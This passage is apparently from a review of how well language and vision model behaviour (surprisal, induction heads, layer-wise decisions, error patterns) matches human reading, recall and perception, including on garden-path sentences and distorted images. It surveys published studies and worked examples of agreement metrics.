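Michaelov and Levy argue that readers often move on before they could have used the full context. People usually spend less than 250 ms on a word, and the eyes need time to prepare each movement, but the brain response linked to activating a word's meaning comes 300 to 500 ms after the reader first sees the word. On this account, large models fit reading times badly because they use more context than a reader can in the time available. Oh and colleagues instead emphasise how much large models learn about rare words. Both explanations could be right, since large models use distant context to predict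 those words. In earlier work that Michaelov and Levy cite, limiting a model's context or memory often improved its fit, which supports a role for context. But Michaelov and Levy's evidence is correlational and does not isolate the cause.

### Sentences that mislead the reader

In a garden-path sentence, the reader adopts one interpretation and then meets a word that rules it out. In "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm," most people at first think the girl fed the lamb, but "remained" makes sense only if someone fed lamb to the girl. Adding "who was" after "girl" removes the ambiguity. The garden-path effect is the extra time people spend reading the same words in the ambiguous version compared with the unambiguous one.

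A bigram model predicts no effect here, because "remained" follows "lamb" in both versions. Michaelov and Levy do not claim that n-grams explain such sentences, but the example shows that a good fit to ordinary text can imply little about the fit to unusual text.

van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, estimated the number of milliseconds per bit from ordinary sentences and applied it to garden-path sentences. The test sentences were therefore novel relative to the data used to fit the conversion rate. They were not necessarily novel to the language models, whose training text may have contained similar constructions. Surprisal correctly predicted that people would slow down, but it greatly underestimated by how much and did not correctly predict which constructions would be hardest.

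*Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with 2,000 people, using self-paced reading. People slowed on the word after "remained" by 202 ms in sentences like the one about the girl who was fed lamb, by 150 ms in "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm", and by 64 ms in "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm."

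In ordinary sentences, each bit of GPT-2 surprisal added about 1.1 ms to the word's own reading time and another 1.1 ms to the next word's. At that rate, "remained" would need about 180 extra bits of surprisal to slow reading of the next word by 202 ms. If GPT-2 gave all 50,257 of its tokens equal probability, each would have a surprisal of just under 16 bits. Surprisal actually rose by about 4 bits across "remained" and the two words after it, which predicts a slowdown of roughly 8 ms, but people slowed by more than 300 ms.

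Many readers never reached the right interpretation. When Huang and colleagues asked questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?", people answered correctly 44% of the time for that construction. A model could predict every reading time and still interpret the sentence differently from people.

Models may underestimate human processing difficulty because they give too little weight to grammar compared with word choice. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen, 2022) separated surprisal due to grammar from surprisal due to word choice, but the predicted effects were still too small.

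### Slowing down and going back

Self-paced reading cannot distinguish a slow first look from a return to earlier words, because each word disappears when the next one appears. *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading whole sentences and compared the results with 409 sets of surprisals from a wide range of language models. The table gives the average slowdown across the three constructions.

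| What the eye tracker measured | People | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the disambiguating word, if the eyes then moved forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Time on the next word, if the eyes then moved forward | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Time on the disambiguating word plus rereading, if the eyes moved back | 313 ms | 29 ms |
| Time on the next word plus rereading, if the eyes moved back | 584 ms | 29 ms |

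The models did well when readers moved forward, except in one construction where people slowed by 33 ms on the next word and GPT-2 predicted a slowdown of only 11 ms. They failed to predict how often readers went back. People were 92% more likely to look back from the disambiguating word in the ambiguous version, but the largest increase any model predicted was 8%.

Changing how surprisal is converted from bits to milliseconds would not solve the problem. Timkey and colleagues compared words in ordinary and garden-path sentences that had similar GPT-2 surprisals. After words with surprisals of 12 to 15 bits, reading time, including rereading, averaged 802 ms in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in garden-path sentences. A formula that used surprisal alone would have to predict the same time for both. Taking surprisal from a model's intermediate layers can improve the fit to some measures, but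 Timkey and colleagues doubt that it would close the gap in rereading.

They think that people go back to earlier words because they have to repair their interpretation, a process that surprisal does not capture. The eye movements fit this explanation well but do not prove it. If people do switch to another procedure in these sentences, a model that shares only their ordinary one will stop matching them.

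The comparison between models is more encouraging for the proposed link. Larger models with more training data predicted smaller garden-path effects, so they were further from people on these sentences as well as on ordinary text. The models' ranking was therefore partly the same on both kinds of text, though no model came close to predicting the full effect. But larger models tend to give lower surprisals in general, which could explain both results without any resemblance in process.

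### Attempts to close the gap

Perhaps language models handle garden-path sentences too easily because they keep more interpretations open than people can. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (*Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, 2026) tested this with networks that build explicit grammatical analyses of a sentence, varying the number of analyses a network could keep from 1 to 1,000.

Tighter limits on the number of analyses produced larger garden-path effects, which were generally greatest with between 2 and 10. (With only one, the analyses were so poor that even the unambiguous sentences caused trouble.) Yet the predicted slowdowns remained far smaller than the human ones, even when the researchers removed every analysis with the correct interpretation. The fit to ordinary sentences improved as the network kept more analyses, up to about 25, with little gain after that. So the version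 that best fitted ordinary reading was not the one closest to people on garden paths. This is evidence against a simple link between the two, although all the versions did badly on garden paths.

Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, came much closer by training on human data. They adjusted GPT-2 so that its surprisals would better predict people's reading times in Huang and colleagues' garden-path sentences, then tested it on held-out sentences that shared neither their ambiguous verbs nor the words at the critical point with the training sentences. The adjustment raised the share of the human slowdown that the smallest GPT-2 captured from 7% to 73% for the "fed" construction, from 19% to 83% for "found", and from 15% to 73% for "attacked".

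The improvement extended to other constructions. Training only on sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained" raised the predicted slowdown for the "found" construction from 9.6 to 51.5 ms and for the "attacked" construction from 18.1 to 48.9 ms. The model trained on all three constructions also fitted ordinary reading better on three datasets. However, it became worse at predicting text, and its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on one of those datasets rose from 53 to 80. This loss may partly explain the better fit, since models can be too good at prediction to fit reading times.

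Yoshida and colleagues tested whether the method could reproduce any given reading difficulty. People find "The reporter that the senator attacked" harder at the verb than "The reporter that attacked the senator", an effect that many researchers attribute to memory. Training on such sentences captured at most 22% of the effect and usually worsened the fit to ordinary text. Despite these limits, Yoshida and colleagues worry that surprisal theory cannot be refuted if researchers can train a model until its probabilities fit.

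This result weakens the argument that no language model's surprisals could explain garden-path effects. It gives less support to the idea that a model that resembles humans on ordinary text will also agree with them on unusual text, because the model needed human data from unusual sentences to succeed. All the reading times came from self-paced reading, so the adjusted model might still fail to predict when people go back and reread.

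### Reading the same text twice

Rereading a familiar passage can also be an unusual test. Gruteke Klein and colleagues analysed an experiment in which each person read ten newspaper articles and then reread two of them. When the models received only the preceding words of the paragraph, their surprisals still predicted reading times on the second reading, but less well than on the first.

The researchers then gave the models the whole paragraph before presenting it again, which was closer to the readers' experience. Surprisals fell almost to zero and in nearly every case no longer predicted reading times. The same happened with all 30 models, probably because they could copy the text from their context. People usually read faster the second time, but few can remember an article word for word after one reading.

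The models' context was too short to include all the articles that people read between readings, so the models' first exposure to a text was often more recent than the readers'. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a further test with intervening paragraphs gave similar results. In this case, a model agreed with people more when it lacked information that they had. The fit on first reading depended on the model having no chance to use its much better memory for exact wording.

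### Whether a frequency effect shows human-like retrieval

People read common words faster than rare ones, and language models usually give common words lower surprisals. A simple table of word counts would show the same effect, so this similarity doesn't establish that both people and models retrieve common words more easily. Oh and colleagues also found that models learn mainly the frequent words in their first 256 training steps. Almost any model trained on ordinary text will therefore show a frequency effect, whether or not it retrieves words as people do.

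Word frequency seems to affect people's reading times even when words are equally predictable in context. Goodkind and Bicknell (2021), in *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal*, tested whether this is only because word counts help correct errors in the models' surprisals. They mixed a language model with simpler statistics. The mixtures that predicted text best gave a weight of only 2% to word frequency, 7% to bigrams or 8% to trigrams (which use the previous two words). The weights inferred from ten people's reading times were 80%, 39% and 44%. Readers therefore rely on these statistics far more than good prediction of the text would require.

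Goodkind and Bicknell suggest that the visual system may become faster at recognising familiar words and phrases, or that people may remember earlier words imperfectly and so rely more on recent ones. Neither explanation requires common words to be easier to retrieve from long-term memory, though they may be. So even the frequency effect in human reading is ambiguous evidence about retrieval.

The comparison is even weaker on the model's side, because a standard transformer performs the same sequence of operations for common and rare words and so has no retrieval time to compare with a person's. The predicted reading times in milliseconds come from the regression. Recall tasks are closer to retrieval, but a model that names dogs before aardvarks may still only be reflecting word frequency, which is one of the foraging model's two cues.

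Shared word statistics are therefore the simpler explanation for a frequency effect in a language model. Words that people use every day at home but seldom write would be a better test. If a model trained only on text treated those words as common, as people do, word counts from that text could not explain the match.

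## Checking whether the resemblance extends inside the model

A table of word counts reproduces the frequency effect, and a random walk reproduces the pauses between clusters, so neither effect is enough to identify the process behind it. Researchers can examine the process more closely in a neural network than in a person, because they can record and change every intermediate value.

Reading a signal out of a layer is the easier method, and the probes for switching in Llama 3 worked this way. A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information, but it doesn't show that later layers use it. To find out whether a component drives the output, researchers have to intervene, usually by disabling the component (*ablation*) and measuring what changes. They also need a control, because disabling almost any part of a network can do some damage.

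List recall is the best case to examine because psychologists have a detailed model of how people do it and researchers have found components in language models that do something similar.

### Recalling a list

In free recall, a person studies a list of words and then recalls them in any order. People tend to remember words from the beginning (*primacy*) and end (*recency*) of the list better than words from the middle. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another that was close to it in the list (*contiguity*), more often one that came after it than one that came before.

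Psychologists measure contiguity by lag. If someone recalls the fifth word of a list and then the sixth, the lag is +1. If they recall the third instead of the sixth, the lag is −2. People's most common lag is +1, followed by −1, +2 and −2, according to *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026).

Language models show some of the same effects. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) notes that they often retrieve information better from the beginning or end of a prompt than from the middle. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch and found that contiguity, primacy and recency effects emerged in the attention heads. But attention fell off gradually only over the words after the matching one, whereas people's recall falls off gradually in both directions.

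### A model of human recall

The context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), which Polyn, Norman and Kahana published in 2009, explains contiguity by a mental context that changes slowly as a person studies the list. The context is a vector t, and the model updates it with each word:

t_i = ρt_{i−1} + βc_i

Here c_i is the context associated with word i from earlier experience, β controls how fast the context changes, and ρ keeps the length of t at 1. The model also stores associations in both directions between each word and the context just before it. At recall, the last word retrieves its old contexts, these enter the current context, and the updated context cues the next word.

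Suppose a person studies cat, table and lamp, in that order, with β = 0.6 and ρ = 0.8, and then recalls table. The three words have nothing in common beforehand. The context stored with table has a similarity of 0.8 to the contexts stored with both cat and lamp, so it cues them equally. Recalling table also brings back its own earlier context. This entered the list context only after table was studied, so it is part of the context stored with lamp (similarity 0.6) but not the one stored with cat (0). If both sources have equal weight, the cue is 0.7 for lamp and 0.4 for cat. The model therefore predicts that people will recall neighbouring words, with a bias towards later ones.

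### How induction heads resemble the model

An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of the word that followed it. If a prompt contains "cat table lamp" and later "cat" again, the head makes "table" more likely.

The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. In one version of the circuit, the earlier head labels each word with the word before it, and the induction head attends to the word labelled "cat". In another, the earlier head retrieves the position where "cat" first occurred, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

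*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) showed that CMR has nearly the same structure as the circuit that retrieves a position. CMR's word-to-context association corresponds to the earlier head, its context-to-word association corresponds to the induction head, and the context takes the place of position.

The correspondence is partly exact. If f_i is the vector for word i, then giving CMR's first memory the current word f_k returns

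Σ (f_i · f_k) t_{i−1}

This is a sum of old contexts, each weighted by how similar its word is to the current one. A simplified attention head, without the softmax step that turns scores into weights, computes the same sum. But CMR updates its context one word at a time, while a transformer can process all positions in parallel. Ji-An and colleagues say it is unclear whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger transformers.

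They also compared CMR with attention heads in 12 trained models. They gave each model a random sequence of words twice, averaged each head's attention scores at every lag, and fitted CMR's four parameters to the result. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the mean squared error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of parameters. The fitted values of β were in the range that fits human recall.

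This close match is only between curves. CMR also fitted some heads that attend to the earlier copy of the current word, which induction heads do not do. In addition, the scores were taken before the softmax, which exponentiates them, so a score 5 points higher than another becomes a weight about 148 times as large. A curve that slopes gently, as people's does, can therefore still produce much more rigid recall than theirs.

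Ji-An and colleagues then disabled the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best and tested the models on ordinary text. They measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token than the 50th, which shows how much it gains from context. Most models gained less with these heads disabled than with the same number of random heads disabled. The researchers caution that other heads may compensate for the disabled ones, and that the disabled heads may matter for reasons unrelated to their resemblance to human memory.

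### Disabling induction heads

Bajaj and colleagues tested recall itself in larger models. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model received 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one from the middle. The researchers then measured the probability the model assigned to each of the other words in the list as the next word. They averaged the results over 5,000 random orders so that the effects of the words' meanings would largely cancel out.

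In five of the eight models, the probability had a clear peak at lag +1. Disabling the 100 strongest induction heads in instruction-tuned Mistral reduced the peak from about 0.043 to 0.014. Disabling 100 heads chosen at random from outside the 300 strongest induction heads instead raised it to 0.069. Base Gemma was the exception, because disabling random heads also nearly eliminated its peak.

The reduction was smaller when the researchers replaced the heads' attention with its average instead of setting it to zero. It was also smaller when they selected the same number of induction heads from only the top or bottom half of the network, so the relevant heads seem to be spread across its layers.

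In the second test, the prompt contained lists of 14 letters, with an exact copy after each list, and the models had to copy a final list. Mistral and Gemma did not learn the task reliably. The table gives the probability that the other models followed a letter with the one that came next in the list.

| Model | No heads disabled | 50 induction heads disabled | 50 random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
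| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Qwen, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Removing induction heads did not always do more damage than removing random heads. With 25 heads disabled in base Llama, random removal did slightly more damage, leaving a probability of 0.46 against 0.54 for induction heads. With 100 disabled in instruction-tuned Qwen, random removal left a probability of 0.00 and removing induction heads left 0.25. Disabling 100 heads probably breaks the network in more general ways. The results at 50 heads are still good evidence that induction heads contribute to ordered recall.

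These results are poor evidence that the models recall lists as people do. People's recall spreads over neighbouring words in both directions, while the models' recall was concentrated almost entirely at lag +1. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that this form of retrieval is specific to transformers. The intervention supports the proposed mechanism, but its output is less human-like than expected from the attention scores.

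### Remembering the order of a novel

A model's behaviour can match people's even more closely while the human mechanism remains unknown. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 people who had finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* within the past 30 days. For each pair of 50-word passages, participants judged which came first in the book. Two Llama 3.1 models answered the same kind of question with the whole novel in their prompt.

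People did little better than chance on passages that were close together and improved as the distance grew. Both models showed the same pattern, and the smaller one's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's at any distance.

A reader could produce this pattern by remembering roughly when each passage occurred, or by working out the order from the plot. To test which method the models used, the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, which destroyed most of the plot, and the models' accuracy hardly changed. The researchers traced the models' judgements to a single attention head that retrieves a code for each passage's position in the text, and report that interventions confirmed the head's causal role.

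No one has given people the same test, because few would read a whole shuffled novel. If readers rely on the plot, they should do much worse than the models on the shuffled version. People and models would then agree on the original book but disagree on the new, shuffled one, even though both show the same distance effect.

### Following a decision through the layers

Besides attention heads, another place to look for a human-like process is the sequence of layers, since a network's provisional answer can change from one layer to the next, as a person's can while thinking. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) looked for this resemblance in 18 language models and two vision models. The study covered six domains: recalling capital cities, choosing a capital from two options, categorising animals, completing sentences that conflict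 with gender stereotypes, judging logical arguments and recognising objects in distorted images. They had human data for all but the sentences about gender.

Using the logit lens, they calculated at each layer

d = log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer)

Their "change of mind" measure uses m, the lowest value of d at any layer. The measure is 0 if m is not negative, and min(0, d at the final layer) − m otherwise. "Time to decision" is the layer from which d stays at or above zero, or the final layer if the model never settles on the correct answer.

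For example, a five-layer model might choose between Springfield and Chicago as the capital of Illinois, with d equal to −0.5, −2, −1, 1 and 3 across its layers. Chicago's lead is largest at the second layer, so change of mind is 0 − (−2) = 2. Springfield leads from the fourth layer on, so time to decision is 4.

Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, although change of mind was not higher for the gender sentences or logical arguments. Medium-sized models showed the most change of mind. When a state or country had a city larger than its capital, OLMo-2 13B typically gave the larger city a higher probability in its middle layers and the capital a higher probability at the end. The smallest GPT-2 gave the larger city a higher probability throughout, while Llama 3.1 405B gave the capital a higher probability throughout.

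Hu and colleagues then predicted people's accuracy and response times, along with signs of hesitation such as deleted letters and indirect mouse movements. Their baseline regression used four measures from the model's final layer: its uncertainty, the probability and rank of the correct answer, and that answer's lead over the wrong one. Adding a measure taken across layers, such as change of mind or time to decision, often improved the fit. The fit also improved when the baseline came from the middle layer, so the improvement did not depend on using a baseline that left out every layer before the last.

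The gains varied widely, and many combinations of model and measure explained almost none of the variation between questions. Larger models predicted people better on logical arguments and worse on animal categories. Hu and colleagues did not alter the layers, so their results can't show that the intermediate changes cause the final answer. The results also don't establish a shared process, because a question with a tempting wrong answer could be hard for people and models for different reasons.

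The distorted images are the only domain with clearly novel inputs. They included photographs with added noise and changed styles, which people and models sorted into 16 categories. The images had no designated wrong answer, so Hu and colleagues could not calculate change of mind or time to decision. They instead tracked the model's uncertainty and its confidence in the correct category across layers. Adding these measures again improved predictions of human behaviour over using the final layer alone. For many of the image sets, the regression also included the strength of the distortion, so the measures had to improve predictions beyond what distortion strength already explained.

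Accuracy was easier to predict than response time, and uncertainty predicted accuracy better than it predicted response time, the reverse of the pattern for text. Two vision models are too few to show whether models that resemble people more also agree with them more. The study also used the models to predict which images people would get right, which a model can do without making the same mistakes as people. If people call a blurred bear a dog and a model calls it a chair, the image may have been hard for both even though their answers differ.

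### Early layers and fast reading

The final layer is also an arbitrary place to measure surprisal. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) calculated it at every layer of 21 language models and compared the results with 15 sets of human data. Early layers generally best fitted fast responses, such as the first look at a word or self-paced reading times. Later layers fitted slower measures, including a brain response about 400 ms after a word appears and the time people take to choose between two possible continuations (the Maze task).

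Even when people read the same stories, surprisal from early layers fit the self-paced reading data better, while surprisal from late layers fit the Maze data better. For self-paced reading, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved the fit by an average of 0.024 in log-likelihood per word, compared with 0.007 for the last fifth. For the Maze task, the average improvement was 0.002 for the first fifth and 0.032 for the last fifth.

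Larger models usually fitted human data as well as smaller ones or better when Kuribayashi and colleagues used the best layer of each model. This qualifies the finding that larger models fit reading times less well, which was based on their final layers. But larger models also tend to have more layers to choose from, and the researchers chose the best layer using the same data on which they reported its fit. They reply that many internal layers, often around 80% in the larger models, fit the data better than the best final layer in the same model family, so the result does not depend on a few layers that fit well by chance.

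Early layers may fit fast reading because they have not yet made much use of context, whether or not their computation resembles a reader's. Their surprisals correlated more strongly with those of a bigram model, and Michaelov and Levy had found that such simple statistics predict ordinary reading times well.

The match between layers and speed also has exceptions. It did not extend to some other measures, such as second looks at a word, and the best layers tended to be deeper in tests on 13 languages. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) reports that later work led by Kuribayashi found that deeper layers fitted best on syntactically difficult sentences. The most human-like layer on ordinary text would therefore be the wrong choice for unusual sentences.

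*The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) instead examines where in the network each word's surprisal changes most. For example, two words' surprisals might both fall from 10 to 3 across four readings taken from early to late in the network, with the first going 10, 4, 3, 3 and the second 10, 10, 9, 3. Most of the change comes early for the first word and late for the second. The average depth of the change, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.21 for the first and 0.79 for the second.

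Across ten models and eight sets of reading data, people read words with changes in late layers more slowly than equally surprising words with changes in early layers. The measure improved predictions of held-out reading times by only 0.00026 in log-likelihood per word, about a third of the gain from the model's uncertainty. The average gain was not significant when Riccio and Maturo treated the eight datasets as a sample of possible datasets. However, the measure did better than a version with the layers shuffled on seven of the eight datasets, and untrained networks gave no gain. The order of the layers therefore seems to carry a little information about reading time.

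### Depth and response time in vision

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) found a similar relation with much less familiar stimuli. Participants saw three images, two of the same object from different angles and one of a different object, and picked the odd one out. Some objects were ordinary, such as chairs, and others were computer-generated shapes unlike anything in everyday life. VGGT, a vision model trained to work out depth and camera position from several views of a scene, matched human accuracy without any training on the task.

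For each trial, the researchers found the solution layer, the earliest layer from which the model's internal similarities consistently picked out the correct image. People took about 31 ms longer for each additional layer. The correlation between solution layer and response time was 0.80 when the researchers averaged over groups of trials, which removes much of the variation between individual trials. After they controlled for the model's confidence, the correlation was 0.16, which means the solution layer accounted for about 2.5% of the remaining variation.

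Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that the relation may reflect shared difficulty rather than a shared procedure. People move their eyes back and forth between the images, while the model processes them in a single pass. The nonsense shapes make the result more relevant to novel inputs than the results of most of the reading studies. But the researchers analysed solution layers only in the one model that reached human accuracy, so they could not test whether models that resemble people more also agree with them more.

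### Comparing networks on unseen inputs

The bracket-sorting experiment by Li and colleagues does have that variation, because it compares many networks. The researchers also trained 79 networks to turn statements into questions. The training sentences were consistent with two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the main clause's auxiliary. The rules differ on a sentence such as "My unicorn that can wait does move the dogs", where the first gives "Can my unicorn that wait does move the dogs?" and the second gives "Does my unicorn that can wait move the dogs?"

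Networks with heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary in familiar sentences usually applied the main-clause rule to new ones. Disabling those heads left the networks' behaviour on new sentences essentially unchanged. The attention pattern therefore predicted well which rule a network would apply, but it did not appear to be necessary for applying that rule.

Conversely, a component can matter more on novel inputs than on familiar ones. When Li and colleagues made attention uniform in the bracket networks, accuracy on familiar strings fell by an average of only 0.6%, while accuracy on new strings often changed a great deal. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. They suggest that backup components may compensate for the missing attention on familiar strings but fail on new ones. A human-like component may therefore be essential on novel inputs even if disabling it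 has little effect on familiar ones.

Causal evidence can still help with prediction. Li and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others in which features with a demonstrated causal role predicted a model's errors on novel inputs better than features without one. The safest practice is to measure both the pattern and the effect of removing it, on novel inputs as well as familiar ones.

Li and colleagues' method predicts a network's response to a new input, but not whether people would give the same response. People's mechanisms are harder to establish, because researchers can't disable parts of a healthy person's memory and must infer the process mostly from behaviour. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out that when two accounts of a network's mechanism both fit the known data, their different predictions for novel inputs can decide between them. The same applies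 to accounts of human mechanisms. A shuffled short story, which people could read in a few minutes, would test whether readers judge order by position or by plot, and whether they still agree with the models once the plot is gone.

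## Measuring agreement with humans on novel inputs

Comparing people and models on a shuffled story would require a score for agreement. Accuracy doesn't measure agreement, because two equally accurate observers may fail on different items.

### Failing on the same items

The usual solution is *error consistency*, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed for comparing people with image-recognition networks. It measures how often two observers are both right or both wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

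error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person recognises 80 of 100 distorted photographs and a model recognises 75. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 of the photographs and both to be wrong on 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, so their expected agreement is 0.65. If they are both right on 67 and both wrong on 12, their observed agreement is 0.79, and their error consistency is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.40. A score of 1 means that they succeed and fail on the same photographs, and 0 means that they agree only as often as expected by chance.

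Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret error consistency as a rate of copying. Two equally accurate observers, for example, would score 0.40 if one copied 40% of the other's successes and failures and produced the rest independently.

The correction for accuracy is incomplete, because a difference in accuracy limits the maximum score. If people are right 75% of the time and a model 95%, the model must be right where people are wrong on at least 20% of items. Their agreement therefore can't exceed 0.80. Agreement expected by chance is 0.725, so the highest possible error consistency is 0.27. A model that is always right scores 0 however people respond. That score is reasonable if we want to know whether the model gives human responses, but it isn't evidence that the model uses a different process.

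High error consistency doesn't establish that a model and humans share a process. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. In a test of whether process resemblance predicts agreement, error consistency is a measure of agreement. A researcher who also used it to measure resemblance would partly be correlating it with itself.

### Giving the same wrong answer

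Two observers can misclassify the same photograph but give different answers. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, imagine two equally accurate systems, one that mislabels bears as cats and another that mislabels them as books. Most people would find the first mistake easier to understand, but both count the same in error consistency.

Their alternative, *misclassification agreement*, uses only the items that both observers get wrong. It applies the same correction for chance, but to the answers themselves. In the example above, the person and the model are both wrong on 12 photographs. Suppose they give the same wrong answer on six of these, and would do so on 20% by chance, given how often each uses each category. The misclassification agreement is then (0.50 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.375.

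With so few shared errors, one more matching answer would raise the score to 0.48. The measure also excludes photographs that only one observer gets wrong, so it can't replace error consistency. Xu and colleagues offer it partly as a less demanding alternative to comparing internal representations.

### Distorted images

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 networks on 17 sets of unusual images in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They showed the same images to several people, which let them compare errors image by image. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask, and people chose one of 16 categories. The short exposure made the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. It also means the data describe people's first impressions, which might differ from their answers after a longer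 look.

On 12 of the 17 sets, models could exceed human accuracy, and the more robust models were no more consistent with people than less robust ones. On the remaining five (sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred images, and images that combine one object's shape with another's texture), people were more accurate than most models, and a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with people.

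Part of this contrast could come from the score itself. Improving a model that is less accurate than people brings the two accuracies closer, which raises the highest score the model can reach. Once the model is more accurate than people, further improvement lowers that maximum. Klein and colleagues warn that a model can look less human for this reason alone.

But accuracy doesn't fully explain agreement with humans. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate than people overall but had low error consistency with them. CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web, came close to people on both measures. The researchers tested whether better labels explained CLIP's advantage and found they did not.

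CLIP's training data also make it hard to say which images were new to it. Geirhos and colleagues think it unlikely that CLIP had seen many of the exact distortions, but it had probably seen more greyscale and low-contrast images than the standard networks had. So some of its agreement with people may be on fairly familiar inputs.

The networks also made very similar errors. In the 2020 tests, standard networks' errors were more consistent with each other than people's were, even though their consistency with people's errors was close to zero on line drawings. Fifty networks that make nearly the same mistakes provide much less evidence than fifty independent ones would.

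### Inputs on which models disagree

If every model gives the same answer to a distorted image, human responses can't show which model is closest to people. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) therefore constructed images on which two models disagree, so that at least one model must differ from human judgment. They started with random noise and adjusted it until, for example, model A detected a 7 but not a 3, and model B detected a 3 but not a 7. An image's score was the lowest of four probabilities: A's probability that a 7 is present, A's that a 3 is absent, B's that a 3 is present, and B's that a 7 is absent. If these are 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, the score is 0.80, which is above the researchers' threshold of 0.75.

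Thirty people viewed 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each digit from 0 to 9. All nine models had been trained on the same set of handwritten digits, so the researchers knew which images were new to the models. Many images built from pairs of standard classifiers contained no digit people could recognise, although each classifier detected one with high confidence.

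The model that best predicted people's ratings overall had learned how images of each digit vary and classified an image by how well each digit could account for it. No model reached the noise ceiling, which the researchers estimated by predicting each person's ratings from everyone else's.

On the ordinary digits alone, the best model overall predicted people's ratings less well than the standard classifiers did. In a second experiment, with small photographs, the best model overall was also not the best on ordinary photographs. A researcher who chose a model by its agreement with people on familiar images would have chosen the wrong one for the novel images.

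Golan and colleagues suggest that people may also recognise objects partly by working out what could have produced an image. If so, the winning model resembles people in process as well as agreeing with them. But the agreement is their evidence for that resemblance, so the result can't also serve as a test of whether one predicts the other.

*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) used the same method with sentences. A hundred people saw pairs of eight-word sentences and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter. The nine models ranged from simple counts of word pairs to GPT-2. On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, even the word-pair counts predicted people's choices quite well, and the models did not differ significantly in accuracy.

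The models differed widely in how well they agreed with people once the researchers chose real sentences on which two models disagreed. GPT-2 did best and the word-pair counts did worst. The gaps widened when the researchers replaced words to create new sentences. GPT-2 gave a higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten people who saw this pair chose the second sentence.

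People also chose between real sentences and altered versions to which a model assigned at least as high a probability. They generally preferred the originals, so every model, including GPT-2, did worse than chance at predicting their choices.

Michaelov and Levy found nearly the reverse ranking for reading times, where the models closest to word-pair counts fitted people best. Both results may be right, because a reader moves on from a word within a fraction of a second but can consider a whole sentence before choosing. Agreement on one kind of response is a poor guide to agreement on another, even when both concern the probability of words.

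A model that predicts 40% of human choices on controversial inputs may still agree with people about most unusual sentences, because the researchers selected pairs on which a rival model disagreed with it. Its score also depends on which rivals they used. The method can't reveal a mistake that all the models share, since it selects only inputs on which they differ.

### Grading images by how hard people find them

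Distortions have no common scale of strength, so no blur setting is obviously equivalent to a given amount of noise, and an average over all strengths includes images that nobody can recognise. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by grading distortions according to how much they lower human accuracy. It uses 14 of the 17 sets from the 2021 test, which give 65 conditions, each a particular distortion at a particular strength.

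For each condition, they converted people's accuracy a into ln(a/(1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. To get the difficulty score, they subtracted the average of these values for undistorted images from the average for distorted ones, then divided by the standard deviation for undistorted ones. On undistorted images, the average was 2.14, or about 89% correct, and the standard deviation was 0.28. If people recognise 60% of the images in a condition, the converted value is 0.41 and the difficulty score is (0.41 − 2.14)/0.28, or about −6.2.

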